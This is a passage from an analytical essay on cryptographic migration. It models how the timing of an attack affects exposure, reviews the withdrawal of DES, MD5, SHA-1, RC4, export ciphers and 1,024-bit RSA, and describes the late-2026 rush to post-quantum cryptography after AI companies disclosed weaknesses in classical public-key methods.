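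Delaying the attack still helps, because old secrets expire while the attackers wait. Before year 10, each year of delay protects a full year's traffic, even in year 8, when four-fifths of users have switched. But the proportion protected is smaller when secrets must be kept for longer. If everything must stay secret for fifty years, an attack in year 3 exposes 52 years' traffic, and a year's delay protects about 2 per cent of it. The same delay reduces the exposure of live systems by 27 per cent.

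In this example, "after the migration" therefore begins in year 10 for signatures and in year 20 for secrets. The gap may be smaller in practice, because signatures take longer to migrate. *A Scenario-Based Evaluation of CRQC+AI Vulnerability Spectrum* (2026) recommends judging key agreement by how long the secrets must last, and signatures by how long certificates and built-in trusted keys remain in use. If key agreement finished migrating in year 5 and signatures in year 15, ten-year secrets and signatures would become safe in the same year. Card payment data, which the paper expects to need secrecy for five to ten years, could be safe sooner than the signatures on the payment terminals.

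A single national deadline therefore protects some secrets much better than others. *GAUGE* (2026) assumes that the last vulnerable traffic stops in 2038, three years after NIST's cut-off. It puts the chance that a quantum computer arrives in time to expose a five-year secret at about 18 per cent, and a thirty-year secret at about 83 per cent. The first figure looks low, because it implies an 18 per cent chance of such a machine by 2043, whereas the experts in the 2025 survey gave at least even odds by about 2040. On their estimates, even a five-year secret sent in 2038 would probably be exposed before the five years were up if someone had recorded it.

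### Which secrets to protect first

Shaw replaces Mosca's yes-or-no answer with the cost, in money, of each further year without migrating. In simplified form, this cost is the value of the new data sent that year, times the share an eavesdropper can record, times the chance that the attack arrives while the data is still secret. Shaw also deducts for data that an ordinary break-in would probably have revealed first.

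Shaw applied this to four publicly documented software systems. In a national identity system, the expected loss from ordinary break-ins to the registration files sent in from enrolment centres was $10,000 a year. Each year of delay in migrating those files added about $800,000, mainly because they had to stay secret for fifty years. For bank records kept for five to fifteen years, the quantum threat raised the costs but did not change which records to protect first.

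For the most important item in each system, the value of the data and the rate at which new data replaced old accounted for 73 to 91 per cent of the uncertainty in these costs, and the date of the quantum computer for only 3 to 17 per cent. Shaw assumed the inputs instead of getting them from the systems' operators, and points out that these percentages depend on the ranges chosen. But the date matters little for the longest-lived data for a reason that does not depend on those ranges. If a secret must last fifty years, a capable machine will almost certainly arrive within that period, so its arriving a few years earlier or later makes little difference.

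### What the model leaves out

In the model, every system is equally valuable. If the last tenth of systems to migrate instead hold half the total value, an attack in year 5 causes an exposure of about 2.7v rather than 1.25v. If the first tenth hold half the value, the exposure is about 0.7v. The order in which systems migrate can therefore matter as much as the arrival date, so m(t) is more useful as a share of value than as a count of machines.

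In the model, attackers do half the damage once half the systems have switched, but they may instead concentrate on the systems that haven't. If they can handle only a fixed number of victims at a time and enough remain, losses continue at the same rate until the migration is nearly over. An attack that becomes possible in year 5 then does about half the total damage of one that becomes possible in year 0, instead of a quarter.

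This limit would be severe for the first quantum computers. Most modern protocols create a fresh key for each conversation, so the attacker has to break each one separately. Blanco-Romero and colleagues give one hour per key as an aggressive assumption about future machines. At that speed, one machine could decrypt fewer than 9,000 conversations a year, while the internet carries roughly ten trillion a day. Its owner would pick government, medical and financial traffic and ignore almost everything else. An eavesdropper can also tell from the opening messages which method the two sides used, and so avoid storing conversations that have already migrated. Halving the vulnerable traffic would hardly hinder such an attacker unless the most valuable half had moved first. The model better fits a cheap attack that runs on ordinary computers.

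The model does not include the cost of migration. Doubling the pace from year 5 saves 0.625v, but that is worthwhile only if the extra engineers and early replacement of equipment cost less. *GAUGE* models the decision as waiting until the attack seems likely enough, with a threshold that depends on the cost of migration and how long the data must stay secret. When the arrival date is known, this rule reduces to Mosca's inequality. Waiting can also make migration more expensive. The NSA warns that equipment bought today without quantum-resistant protection may need its hardware replaced later.

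Haste can also cause mistakes. Schneier complained that many patches were "sloppily written and poorly tested", and a rushed change of cryptography could go wrong in similar ways. Suppose half of all systems switch at double speed and one in twenty of those stays vulnerable for ten years without anyone noticing. The mistakes would add 0.25v, or two-fifths of what the extra speed saved.

Finally, the formula applies only to attacks on the old system. If the attack breaks the replacement, the vulnerable share is m(t).

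## Do attacks cause migrations? The record of withdrawn ciphers

Delaying an attack reduces exposure much less if organisations migrate only after an attack frightens them. Six older cryptographic methods provide some evidence of whether organisations wait for an attack, because most users have already replaced these methods. The dates below cover only public knowledge, so the "first practical attack" is the first announced publicly.

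| Old method | First serious public weakness | First practical attack | Replacement ready | Withdrawal | Known harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DES | 1977 | 1997–98 | 1999 (Triple DES), 2001 (AES) | 2005 | No large theft documented |
| MD5 | 1996 | 2004 (collisions), 2008 (forged authority) | 1995 (SHA-1), 2002 (SHA-256) | 2011–14 | Flame malware, found in 2012 |
| SHA-1 | 2005 | February 2017 | 2002 (SHA-256) | Early 2017 (browsers) | A damaged software archive |
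| RC4 | 2001 | 2001 (Wi-Fi), 2015 (web) | 2004 (Wi-Fi), 2008 (web) | 2015–16 (web) | Card thefts over old Wi-Fi |
| Export ciphers | Weak by design | 1995–99, and 2015 by forced fallback | 2000 (worldwide) | 2015–16 | None documented |
| 1,024-bit RSA | 2003 | None published | Longer keys, available throughout | 2013–14 (web certificates) | None documented |

### DES

The US government adopted the Data Encryption Standard (DES), a symmetric cipher, in 1977. Its keys are 56 bits long, so there are about 7.2 × 10¹⁶ possible keys. That year the cryptographers Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman estimated that a $20 million machine could try them all in about a day. The government thought the danger was remote and reaffirmed the standard in 1983, 1988 and 1993.

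The first public break came in June 1997, when volunteers pooled thousands of computers over the internet to find a single key. In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, found a key in 56 hours with a purpose-built machine that cost less than $250,000.

NIST had announced its search for a successor to DES in January 1997, before either demonstration, so the attacks did not start the replacement. They probably hastened it. In October 1999 NIST restricted DES to older systems and told everyone else to use Triple DES, which applies the cipher three times. AES followed in 2001, and NIST withdrew DES in 2005, seven years after the EFF, a small charity, had broken it.

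Even then, some equipment kept using DES. In 2013 the German researcher Karsten Nohl showed that many SIM cards still relied on it to protect updates from phone networks. He estimated that an attacker could take over the cards in hundreds of millions of phones.

### MD5 and the Flame malware

MD5 is a hash function from the early 1990s. In 1996 the cryptographer Hans Dobbertin found collisions in its central component and recommended that designers move to other functions. SHA-1 was already available, but many software makers stayed with MD5, and some certificate authorities were still using it after Xiaoyun Wang and colleagues published collisions for the full function in August 2004.

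In December 2008, seven researchers announced that they had used MD5 collisions and about 200 PlayStation 3 consoles to create a certificate authority that every major browser trusted. They could have used it to impersonate any website, but they had given its certificate an expiry date in the past to make it harmless. Within hours, VeriSign, which owned the authority they had fooled, stopped using MD5 to sign the affected certificates.

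VeriSign kept using MD5 through four years of published collisions and stopped after one demonstration. However, it said it had already planned to finish phasing out MD5 by the end of January 2009. If so, the demonstration brought the last step forward by only a month, and is weaker evidence that attacks cause migrations than the timing suggests.

The researchers had collected 30,000 website certificates, of which about 9,000 carried MD5 signatures. But one authority that still used MD5 exposed every website, including those with newer certificates, because browsers trusted a certificate from any authority for any website. For a signature method, the vulnerable share in the exposure model is therefore the share of users whose software still accepts it. That share stayed close to 100 per cent until browser and operating system makers began rejecting MD5 certificates in 2011.

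In May 2012 security companies found Flame, espionage software that had infected computers in Iran and elsewhere in the Middle East. It spread across local networks by posing as an update from Microsoft, using a certificate its makers had forged through an MD5 collision. One of Microsoft's licensing services had kept issuing certificates with MD5 signatures after the 2008 demonstration. The forgery apparently dates from early 2010. The *Washington Post* reported that the United States and Israel had developed Flame together.

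The demonstration quickly changed the behaviour of a certificate company, but not that of a neglected part of one of the world's largest software firms. The Dutch cryptographer Marc Stevens, one of the seven researchers, found that the forgery used a form of collision attack that nobody had published, so Flame's makers had evidently done their own research. If academics had kept quiet about MD5, Flame would probably still have worked, and other organisations would have had less reason to stop using the function.

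### SHA-1

In February 2005 Wang and two colleagues showed how to find SHA-1 collisions in about 2⁶⁹ steps, roughly 2,000 times fewer than the 2⁸⁰ its designers had intended. The attack still required more computing than almost anyone had. SHA-1's replacement, SHA-256, had been a standard since 2002.

NIST told federal agencies in 2006 to stop using SHA-1 for new signatures by the end of 2010, then extended the deadline to the end of 2013. Most website owners ignored this guidance. In February 2014 the monitoring company Netcraft found that NIST had just obtained a new certificate signed with SHA-1 for its own website.

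The browser makers had more success. Microsoft announced in 2013 that Windows would stop accepting SHA-1 certificates, and Google announced in 2014 that Chrome would show increasingly severe warnings about them. With a few exceptions, certificate authorities stopped issuing them at the start of 2016. Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, reported that the share of secure connections using SHA-1 certificates fell from 3.5 per cent in May 2016 to 0.8 per cent in October.

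Google and the Dutch research institute CWI published the first SHA-1 collision, which they called SHAttered, on 23 February 2017. Chrome had stopped accepting SHA-1 certificates from public authorities the month before. The only well-known damage occurred by accident, when an engineer on WebKit, the software behind Apple's Safari browser, added the two colliding files to the project's archive as a test. The archive stopped working because it could not distinguish between them.

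Nearly the whole web had therefore migrated before anyone outside government could find a collision. But an attack may have been partly responsible for the migration, because Google's 2014 announcement cited MD5, in which the same kind of weakness had already led to a practical attack.

Some users could not meet the deadline. In early 2016 the payment company Worldpay had about 10,000 card terminals that accepted only SHA-1 certificates, and Mozilla agreed to let a certificate authority issue nine more SHA-1 certificates for them. SHA-1 also remained in software archives and in uses where collisions do no harm. In 2020 two researchers spent about $75,000 on computing to produce a more flexible kind of collision, which they used to forge an endorsement of someone's identity in an email encryption system. NIST now plans to end all use of SHA-1 in government systems by the end of 2030, 25 years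 after Wang's warning.

### RC4

RC4 is a symmetric cipher that failed at different times in different products. In 2001 cryptographers found serious flaws in it, and within weeks others had used those flaws to break WEP, the original encryption for Wi-Fi. A stopgap went on sale in 2003, and a full replacement based on AES followed in 2004.

In July 2005 thieves entered the network of the American retailer TJX, reportedly through a shop's Wi-Fi that still used WEP. Over the next year and a half they took at least 45.7 million payment card numbers. TJX was replacing WEP during that time and finished in January 2007. An attack on WEP had been public for four years when the thieves broke in, and TJX could have bought better equipment, but this was not enough to make it move in time.

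The Wi-Fi attack did not work on web connections, which used RC4 more carefully. In 2011 researchers published BEAST, an attack on the way browsers then used AES, and many security advisers told website owners to switch to RC4. The attack caused a migration, but to a cipher with known flaws. In *Coming of Age*, Kotzias, Razaghpanah and colleagues found RC4 in about 60 per cent of the web connections they observed in 2012.

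In 2013 researchers showed that RC4 could leak parts of web traffic too. Website owners had no obvious alternative. Cloudflare explained that both popular ciphers had known attacks, and that the stronger form of AES was available only in TLS 1.2, which few browsers supported. TLS 1.2 had been a published standard since 2008. By early 2014 every major browser had enabled it by default. The attacks very likely contributed to this change, since progress had been slow for five years.

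Getting rid of RC4 took longer. In 2014 Cloudflare found that only about 0.000002 per cent of requests to its network still used the cipher, many of them from older phones or through intermediary servers. It left RC4 switched on because even this share meant thousands of people. The internet's standards body prohibited RC4 in TLS in February 2015. That July, SBA Research's *RC4 in HTTPS* (2015) reported that, of more than two million web servers scanned, 61.7 per cent still allowed RC4 and 16 per cent preferred it to safer ciphers. By then, attackers could recover a login cookie within days. Browser makers stopped supporting the cipher in 2016, which protected their users whatever the servers allowed.

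RC4 survived inside company networks that run Windows. Senator Ron Wyden blamed Microsoft's continued support for it after a 2024 ransomware attack on Ascension, an American hospital chain, exposed the records of 5.6 million people. This is a doubtful example of a broken cipher causing harm, because the technique Wyden described relies on guessing weak passwords, which the old RC4 option makes much faster, and doesn't need any of the flaws cryptographers had found in RC4 itself.

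### Export ciphers

In the 1990s US law restricted the export of strong encryption, so American companies built weak versions of their ciphers for foreign customers. These versions used RSA keys of at most 512 bits. In August 1999 a team from six countries factored a 512-bit number. According to the press release circulated in *RSA-155 factored last weekend* (Hirschfeld, 1999), 95 per cent of the keys then protecting online commerce were that size. The US government relaxed its rules in January 2000, and new browsers everywhere could then use strong encryption.

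For the next 15 years, hardly anyone chose export ciphers, but many servers still accepted them. Then, as Threatpost reported, researchers published three attacks within 364 days, starting in March 2015. An attacker who controlled the network could use FREAK to make a vulnerable browser and server fall back to a 512-bit RSA key. Logjam did the same for Diffie–Hellman key agreement, and DROWN exploited an obsolete protocol that many servers still supported. In each case, someone with a modern browser could lose the protection of modern encryption because of a rule the government had abandoned in 2000.

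Logjam affected 8.5 per cent of the million most popular websites, according to *A Retrospective On The Use of Export Cryptography* (Adrian, 2016). Of these, 82 per cent used the same prime number, which came with the Apache web server. Most of the work in breaking Diffie–Hellman depends only on the prime, so an attacker could do that work once and reuse the results against all of those sites.

Browser makers released fixes within weeks or months. They had little to migrate, because their users already had strong ciphers. The attacks caused the withdrawal that should have happened in 2000. Without them, servers might have kept accepting export ciphers for many more years. Nobody has documented a theft that used FREAK or Logjam.

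### 1,024-bit RSA

The web stopped using 1,024-bit RSA keys before anyone had publicly shown they could break one. In 2003 the cryptographers Adi Shamir and Eran Tromer published a design for a machine that they thought could factor a 1,024-bit number in a year for about $10 million. In 2007 the Japanese telecommunications company NTT and two European universities factored a 1,017-bit number whose special form made it much easier to factor than a real key. In 2009 another team factored an ordinary 768-bit number and judged that a 1,024-bit key would be about 1,000 times harder. Scientific American's *Record 232-digit number from cryptography challenge factored* notes that 1,024-bit keys were in wide use at the time.

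NIST and the industry body for web certificates both set the end of 2013 as the deadline to stop making new signatures and certificates with 1,024-bit keys. Browser makers then removed certificate authorities' old keys from their lists of trusted keys. This migration was much easier than the current one because most software could already handle longer RSA keys and nobody had to agree on a new method.

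The public factoring record stood at 250 digits from 2020 until 2026. On 3 September 2026 Eric Lu, an engineer at the AI company Cognition, announced that he had factored a 260-digit (862-bit) number. Scientific American's *Was this record-setting encryption crack a fluke—or the new normal?* reported at first that he had apparently not used AI, but kjfriedo's *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti* reported that AI agents and graphics chips had both helped. On 19 September Stephen Weis of Anthropic factored an 896-bit number with the company's Claude model (Weis 2026, *RSA-896*). Ivezic (2026), in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*, reported that Weis had used graphics chips that would otherwise have been idle, and that 2,048-bit keys remained out of reach of ordinary computers.

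After these records, *A Scenario-Based Evaluation of CRQC+AI Vulnerability Spectrum* put the price of factoring a 1,024-bit key at about $30 million of rented computing. In November, Google DeepMind and academic cryptographers published a method for factoring such keys in bulk. Antipov (2026), in *Четыре миллиарда запросов ради одной подделки. ИИ испытал границы RSA*, reported that the preparation would cost about as much as breaking one key, and each key after that about a thirtieth as much. If both estimates are right, ten keys would cost roughly $40 million instead of $300 million. Nobody has yet implemented the method. Bernstein and Lange (2014), in *Batch NFS*, had already calculated that attacking many RSA keys together would cost less per key.

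In a separate line of work, academics forged 1,024-bit signatures in August 2026 without factoring the key. This took 1,380 core-years of computing, equivalent to one processor core running for 1,380 years. DeepMind's agents did the same in November with 391 core-years, mainly by improving the code and organising the calculation better, according to Antipov. The attacker must first get the signing device to process about four billion chosen inputs, and DeepMind used a software imitation of the device. Schneier explained on his blog, in *Entries Tagged "RSA"* (2026), that the August attack works only on signatures without the usual formatting, and that the underlying research dates from 2007. DeepMind's version also works on some formatted signatures, but only on devices that let the caller control more than half of what they sign.

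If these results had appeared in 2010, an attacker with enough money could have impersonated a bank or read its customers' traffic. Today no mainstream browser accepts such a key from a website. In an extreme example of late arrival, the engineer Matthew McPherrin factored two 512-bit certificate authority keys from 1999 on his desktop computer, in about 30 hours each. McPherrin (2026) explained in *I've factored the RSA keys of a Certificate Authority…* that the keys would deceive only someone running Netscape 4.51 with the clock set back more than twenty years, and he estimated that no one does this.

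Some 1,024-bit keys are still in use, though. *A Scenario-Based Evaluation* considers them a present danger in embedded devices and old chains of trust. NIST's rules still allow systems to check old 1,024-bit signatures, but not to create new ones. The keys also remain in email. Mail servers sign messages on a company's behalf with a system called DKIM, whose 2018 rules require receivers to accept keys as short as 1,024 bits. Spending $30 million to forge a company's email is rarely worthwhile, but spending it to break a firmware key could be, since one key may control every device of a given model.

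Old recordings of encrypted traffic are also at risk. Until about 2013, most websites set up connections in a way that let anyone who later obtained the site's RSA key decrypt all the recorded traffic that used it. An agency that recorded a foreign ministry's traffic in 2011 may need to factor only one number to read it.

### Whether early attacks help

APNIC's *Coming of age* (2018), in which Kotzias and colleagues summarize their own work, describes a protocol that has had to change constantly in response to new attacks. If attacks are the main reason people migrate, there is a strong case for an early attack, because users would begin replacing the weak method while fewer people and devices depended on it. The exposure model assumes a fixed number of systems, but the internet grew enormously over this period. An attack on export ciphers in 1999 could have harmed online shopping, whereas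 the same attack in 2015 could also have harmed hospitals and phone banking.

The dates only partly support this view. SHA-1 was available before researchers found the first serious weakness in MD5, and SHA-256 before they found the first in SHA-1. NIST began looking for AES before the first public break of DES. Longer RSA keys were available all along. In these cases, standards bodies and cryptographers prepared the replacement because they expected attacks to improve, without waiting for a working one.

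MD5 and SHA-1 each had a warning period of about 12 years, from 1996 to 2008 and from 2005 to 2017. When researchers used MD5 to forge a certificate authority, every major browser still accepted MD5 signatures. By the time researchers found a SHA-1 collision, Chrome had stopped accepting SHA-1 certificates and the other large browsers were following. The length of warning can't explain this difference. A better explanation is that browser makers had set dates after which SHA-1 certificates would stop working, so website owners had to act whether or not the theoretical weaknesses worried them. This comparison rests on only two cases, and the browser makers had also learned from MD5, so the SHA-1 migration was not fully independent of attacks.

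Attacks seem to matter most at the end of a migration. Kotzias and colleagues found that browsers adopted new methods quickly and dropped old ones slowly. Cloudflare's decision to keep RC4 shows why. Switching off an old method immediately inconveniences some customers, while the risk of leaving it on usually goes unnoticed until someone publishes an attack.

Delaying an attack is most useful when someone with the power to enforce a withdrawal date has already set one, as the US government has for RSA and elliptic-curve methods in its own systems. Browser makers were already forcing websites off SHA-1 between 2014 and 2017, so each month without a collision reduced the number of people one could harm. But hardly anyone was working on removing export ciphers between 2000 and 2015, so the delay before FREAK mostly let the problem persist.

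### What secret use would hide

The table contains little known harm, but late withdrawals may be less safe than this suggests, because an eavesdropper who decrypts a copy of a message leaves nothing for the sender or receiver to find. A forged signature leaves a file that someone may discover later, and the clearest case of a government exploiting one of these weaknesses, Flame, depended on a forged signature. We would expect this whether or not governments had also read DES and RC4 traffic without anyone noticing.

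Governments have kept such abilities secret for a long time. *A Scenario-Based Evaluation* notes that Britain and the United States took decades to reveal that they had broken the German Enigma machine in the Second World War. In the 1970s the IBM team that designed DES discovered a powerful way to attack ciphers and kept it secret at the NSA's request. Academics published the same technique around 1990. In 2013 the activist Jacob Appelbaum, who had worked with leaked NSA documents, said the agency could break RC4 in real time, but nobody has published proof.

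The Logjam researchers had better evidence. They calculated that a government could break the most common 1,024-bit prime for Diffie–Hellman with special hardware costing hundreds of millions of dollars, and then read connections to 18 per cent of the million most popular secure websites. Breaking a second prime would let it read connections to about two-thirds of the servers for one common kind of virtual private network, which companies use to connect their offices. The researchers also found that leaked descriptions of the NSA's attacks on these networks were consistent with such a break, although they could not show that one had happened.

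The same doubt applies to 1,024-bit RSA, which otherwise looks like the best example of an attack arriving after withdrawal. If Shamir and Tromer's $10 million estimate was even roughly right, a large intelligence agency could have afforded a machine to break these keys ten years before websites gave them up. The attack may therefore have been available to an agency while half the world's banks were using the keys, even though it reached academics only after withdrawal.

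A secret attack can't prompt anyone to migrate. If an intelligence agency is the attacker, migration therefore continues at its existing pace, and delaying the agency's capability reduces exposure by the full amount in the model. Delaying public discovery of the same weakness keeps the method from criminals for longer, but if an agency already has the method, the delay also gives it more time to read the traffic of people who have not been warned.

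## Arrival in mid-migration: post-quantum cryptography in 2026

When Anthropic and OpenAI found weaknesses in widely used cryptography in 2026, they told the US government and kept their methods secret. Defenders had a warning, and nobody had publicly reported an attack. The discovery came in the middle of the migration to post-quantum cryptography, but the dangerous capability may not have arrived yet. The value of the warning depends on how far along each part of the migration was.

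### Where the migration stood

NIST chose its first four algorithms in July 2022, six years after its call for candidates and two years before the final standards. Schneier (2022) wrote about the choice in a blog post, *NIST Announces First Four Quantum-Resistant Cryptographic Algorithms*.

Some developers deployed hybrids before the standards were final. OpenSSH, a tool administrators use to log in to remote computers, made a hybrid its default in April 2022, according to a 2024 post on the cryptographer Daniel Bernstein's blog, cr.yp.to. Google switched its internal traffic to a hybrid that November and added one to Chrome in August 2023. By December 2026, hybrids had carried real traffic for more than four years.

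The older half of these hybrids uses elliptic-curve cryptography, which works like Diffie–Hellman but with points on a curve instead of remainders. A simple rule combines two points into a third. Combining a point with itself a secret number of times is quick, even if the number has nearly 80 digits, but nobody has published a quick way to recover the number from the result. For a 256-bit curve, the best published attack takes about 2¹²⁸ steps, so a 256-bit key protects about as well as a 3,072-bit RSA key. The two most common curves of this size are P-256, a NIST standard, and Curve25519, which browsers use in their hybrids. P-384 is a larger curve of the same type as P-256.

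The roll-out of post-quantum key agreement on the web was well under way. GeekRadar's *Cloudflare is speeding up its post-quantum upgrade. Website identity is next* (2026) reported that 73 per cent of human connections to Cloudflare used it, up from just over 50 per cent a year earlier. Rudra's *Mozilla Is Fast-Tracking Post-Quantum Encryption in Firefox to Keep You Protected* (2026) put the figure for Firefox's secure connections at 52 per cent.

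These figures differ partly because both ends of a connection have to support the new method. Cloudflare's servers support it, so most of Cloudflare's missing 27 per cent probably comes from old browsers and devices. Current versions of Firefox also support it, so most of Firefox's missing 48 per cent probably comes from servers that nobody has upgraded. Cloudflare's figure also leaves out the connection from Cloudflare to the website's own server, which the site's owner has to upgrade separately.

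The switch can be very easy once shared software includes the new method. In *How we deployed post-quantum TLS without any code changes*, Martin (2026) describes how the password manager 1Password made the switch. The company changed one setting on its servers for a launch in March 2026, then changed one software component in its apps for a second launch in September. Martin credits the cryptographic agility the company had already built in.

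Websites had barely begun to adopt post-quantum certificates. The connections in Cloudflare's 73 per cent still used classical certificates to prove the website's identity. Wickramasinghe, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, scanned a million public websites between July 2025 and March 2026 and found a similar split, in which one hybrid dominated key agreement but authentication lagged behind. In its headline on the study, *Communications of the ACM* called key agreement "the Easy Half" of the move to post-quantum TLS.

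Size is the main obstacle for certificates, because a website may send several of the bulky new signatures at the start of each connection. Browser makers and certificate authorities plan to avoid this with Merkle tree certificates. An authority arranges a large batch of certificates in a tree of hashes, where each hash combines the two below it, and signs only the top one. Each website then sends the few hashes that link its own certificate to the top. For a batch of a million certificates, a website sends 20 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 640 bytes, about a quarter of the size of one ML-DSA signature. Browsers can fetch the signed tops in advance. According to GeekRadar, Cloudflare has tested the system with Chrome and expects to begin issuing these certificates in the first months of 2027, but Cloudflare still needs approval before Chrome will trust them.

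In July 2024 the White House estimated that migrating the federal government's priority systems to post-quantum cryptography between 2025 and 2035 would cost about $7.1 billion, not including national security systems. That estimate predates the faster timetable the president ordered in June 2026.

### The deadlines

The nearest deadline was 1 January 2027, when the NSA's purchasing rule takes effect. Google had set a target of 2029 for its own systems.

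Press accounts disagree about when the June 2026 executive order requires federal agencies to finish migrating. Otto wrote that it moved the deadline from 2035 to 2030, and Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump Issues Executive Order to Fast-Track Post-Quantum Migration* gave 2030, or 2031 for some uses. Matishak and Martin reported that agencies still have until 2035, with earlier dates for high-value and high-impact systems. The White House's summary, *President Donald J. Trump Secures the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (2026), fits Matishak and Martin's account best, because it applies the 2030 and 2031 dates only to "high value assets for certain uses".

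According to the law firm Wiley's *The Next Frontier of Quantum Innovation*, the 2030 date for key agreement and the 2031 date for signatures apply to high-value assets and high-impact systems. A high-impact system is one where a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability could do severe or catastrophic harm. Classified and military networks follow the NSA's schedule instead.

The order also created roles and planning requirements that turned out to be useful in December. Each agency had 30 days to name someone to lead its migration, according to Digital Watch's *US sets post-quantum cryptography deadlines for federal systems*. The Office of Management and Budget had 90 days to issue instructions and did so in two days. *OMB issues instructions for agency migration to quantum-proof encryption* (Kelley, 2026) reports that it told agencies to migrate in phases and submit plans. By the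 time the AI companies' findings became public, every agency should have had a named official and a plan due or already written.

### How large a quantum computer would need to be

Until December, these deadlines were based on the threat from quantum computers, and estimates of how large a machine would be needed to break current encryption had been falling quickly. Qubits make frequent errors, so a quantum computer has to combine many physical qubits into each reliable one. In 2019 Craig Gidney of Google and the Swedish cryptographer Martin Ekerå estimated that breaking a 2,048-bit RSA key would take 20 million physical qubits and eight hours. In May 2025 Gidney lowered the estimate to fewer than a million qubits running for less than a week.

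Elliptic curves can be broken with a smaller machine because their keys are short, and the work in Shor's method depends on key length. According to Quantum Computing Report, Google's quantum researchers cut the estimated resources for breaking a 256-bit curve by a factor of 20 in spring 2026. They estimated that the attack would take fewer than 500,000 physical qubits and a few minutes. At about the same time, researchers at Caltech and the start-up Oratomic estimated that a machine using individual atoms as qubits might need only about 10,000 of them, but would take much longer.

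No existing quantum computer comes close to breaking real keys. Cloudflare observed in its 2025 review that the largest number anyone had factored on a quantum computer "without cheating" was 15, but it warned against waiting for a more impressive record. Even conservative estimates put less than three years between the day quantum computers overtake ordinary ones at factoring and the day they can break real keys.

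The spring estimates had already changed some plans. Cloudflare responded with a new timetable that prioritized certificates and other forms of authentication and aimed to finish in 2029. The migration was therefore speeding up months before anyone outside a small circle knew about the AI companies' findings.

### The announcements of December 2026

The timeline in *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography* (Mowshowitz, 2026) begins with rumours. On 25 November, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote that he was virtually certain AI companies had major unreleased cryptographic results. Five days later, Anthropic published papers about lattice methods, which many people later confused with the weaknesses in older cryptography.

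On 2 December, the NSA and two other US agencies confirmed in their joint statement that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting cryptography in use, but said these posed no immediate and widespread threat. The NSA separately told operators of national security systems to speed up. According to Otto, it asked them to list every public-key algorithm they use, decide what to do about equipment they cannot patch, and move to TLS 1.3, the current version of the protocol for secure web connections. It also told them to find and remove several methods that websites, software makers and cryptocurrencies use widely. Matishak and Martin noted that the NSA did not describe these methods as broken and does not approve any of them for national security systems anyway.

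Late that evening, Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle urged organisations to adopt post-quantum encryption "as soon as possible". Kovacs (2026) reported in *Governments, Tech Giants Urge Faster Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* that British and Australian agencies also called for faster adoption.

The British advice was calmer. Richard Horne, who runs the NCSC, told organisations with sensitive data, critical systems or complicated technology to bring their plans forward. For most others he recommended a "measured approach" and better security in general. British officials also confirmed that the undisclosed discovery existed, but saw "no immediate threat".

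On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI said the warning came from weaknesses their researchers had separately found "in recent months" while testing unreleased models. The flaws are in the mathematics, so no software patch can remove them, and they do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. The companies had promptly reported the flaws to the US government and consulted it about what to disclose and when. They also said the findings were unrelated to Anthropic's lattice papers, which contradicts early reports that the papers had prompted the NSA's advisory.

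The companies said they test their models for such abilities before release, partly to give defenders time to act. They restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models. They are also strengthening the safeguards that stop their models from helping people develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. They did not name the affected algorithms, publish their methods or say exactly when they found the weaknesses.

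Outsiders could only infer which algorithms to worry about. Filippo Valsorda, whom Tsai quotes, compared the methods the NSA wanted removed with those it still accepted. He concluded that 256-bit elliptic curves were probably broken or much weaker than thought, while RSA and P-384 might still serve as stopgaps. Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, who had received a briefing, warned more broadly that people should assume the problem affected "anything that uses RSA or Elliptic Curve cryptography".

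Some evidence favors Valsorda's account. The NSA knew about the findings and still suggested 3,072-bit RSA as a stopgap for systems that cannot yet migrate. It probably would not have done so if RSA were failing as badly as the smaller curves. But Prince may have been giving advice that would still hold if attacks improved, or trying not to hint at where the weakness lies.

Mozilla described a significant advance in attacking at least one widely used public-key system with ordinary computers. Rudra reports that nobody had told Mozilla what was behind the advisory, so Mozilla may have been working from the same clues as Valsorda, and its statement may not be independent confirmation.

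### How plans changed

Several organisations brought their dates forward within three days.

| Organisation | Earlier plan | Plan in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and OpenAI | "Several years out" | First half of 2027, critical systems earlier |
| Cloudflare | 2029 | End of 2027 |
| Google Chrome, P-256 certificate authority keys | No end date announced | Trust ends on 15 March 2027 |
| US federal agencies | 2030, 2031 and 2035 | Same dates, with advice to move faster |

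Cloudflare's change is the easiest to attribute to the AI findings. In late September, the company was still working towards 2029, using an AI tool to search its code for cryptography (Cloudflare, *Using AI to chart a course for our post-quantum migration*, 2026). In its December announcement, Cloudflare (2026) gave AI-accelerated research as the reason for the new date. The new deadline covers its own products and infrastructure and requires nothing of its customers.

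Chrome's decision affects far more people. Google's Chrome security team announced in *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026) that the browser would stop trusting certificate authorities' P-256 keys on 15 March 2027. Visitors to a website that still depends on such a key will see a full-page warning. Mozilla also announced a move away from P-256.

Hurst (2026), in *Why your CA is about to have a busy December*, counted the certificates the change affects. Chrome trusts 340 authority certificates with P-256 keys, which belong to eight of the 43 organisations in its programme. About 23 per cent of unexpired web certificates depend on them, or 25 per cent by Google's count. Google's certificate authority accounts for about two-thirds of these. Hurst, who founded that authority, thinks Google's willingness to disrupt it in December, when most technical teams avoid making changes, supports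 Valsorda's reading.

Authorities will issue the replacements with RSA or P-384 keys, which are not post-quantum, and Google describes the step as an interim measure. Hurst explains that his team originally chose P-256 because its signatures are smaller and quicker to check. A quantum computer would break P-256 and P-384 at about the same time, so the larger curve seemed to offer no extra protection against the threat everyone was planning for. An attack that runs on ordinary computers might break one curve years before the other, which would make the choice of curve matter.

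Even this limited step could prevent much harm. As with MD5, an attacker who could recover one authority's P-256 key could impersonate every website to Chrome's users, including the three-quarters of sites whose certificates do not depend on such keys. If attackers had this ability on 3 December, when Google made its announcement, all of Chrome's users would be vulnerable for the 102 days until 15 March, an exposure of 0.28v in the exposure model. If Chrome instead kept trusting the keys until the end of 2029, the exposure would be about 3.1v, eleven times as much.

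Chrome's rule applies only to the authorities' keys, so an attacker could still break an individual website's P-256 key and impersonate that site. Google encourages website owners to replace those keys but has not set a date for rejecting them. The rule also exempts private authorities that companies have added to Chrome for their own networks.

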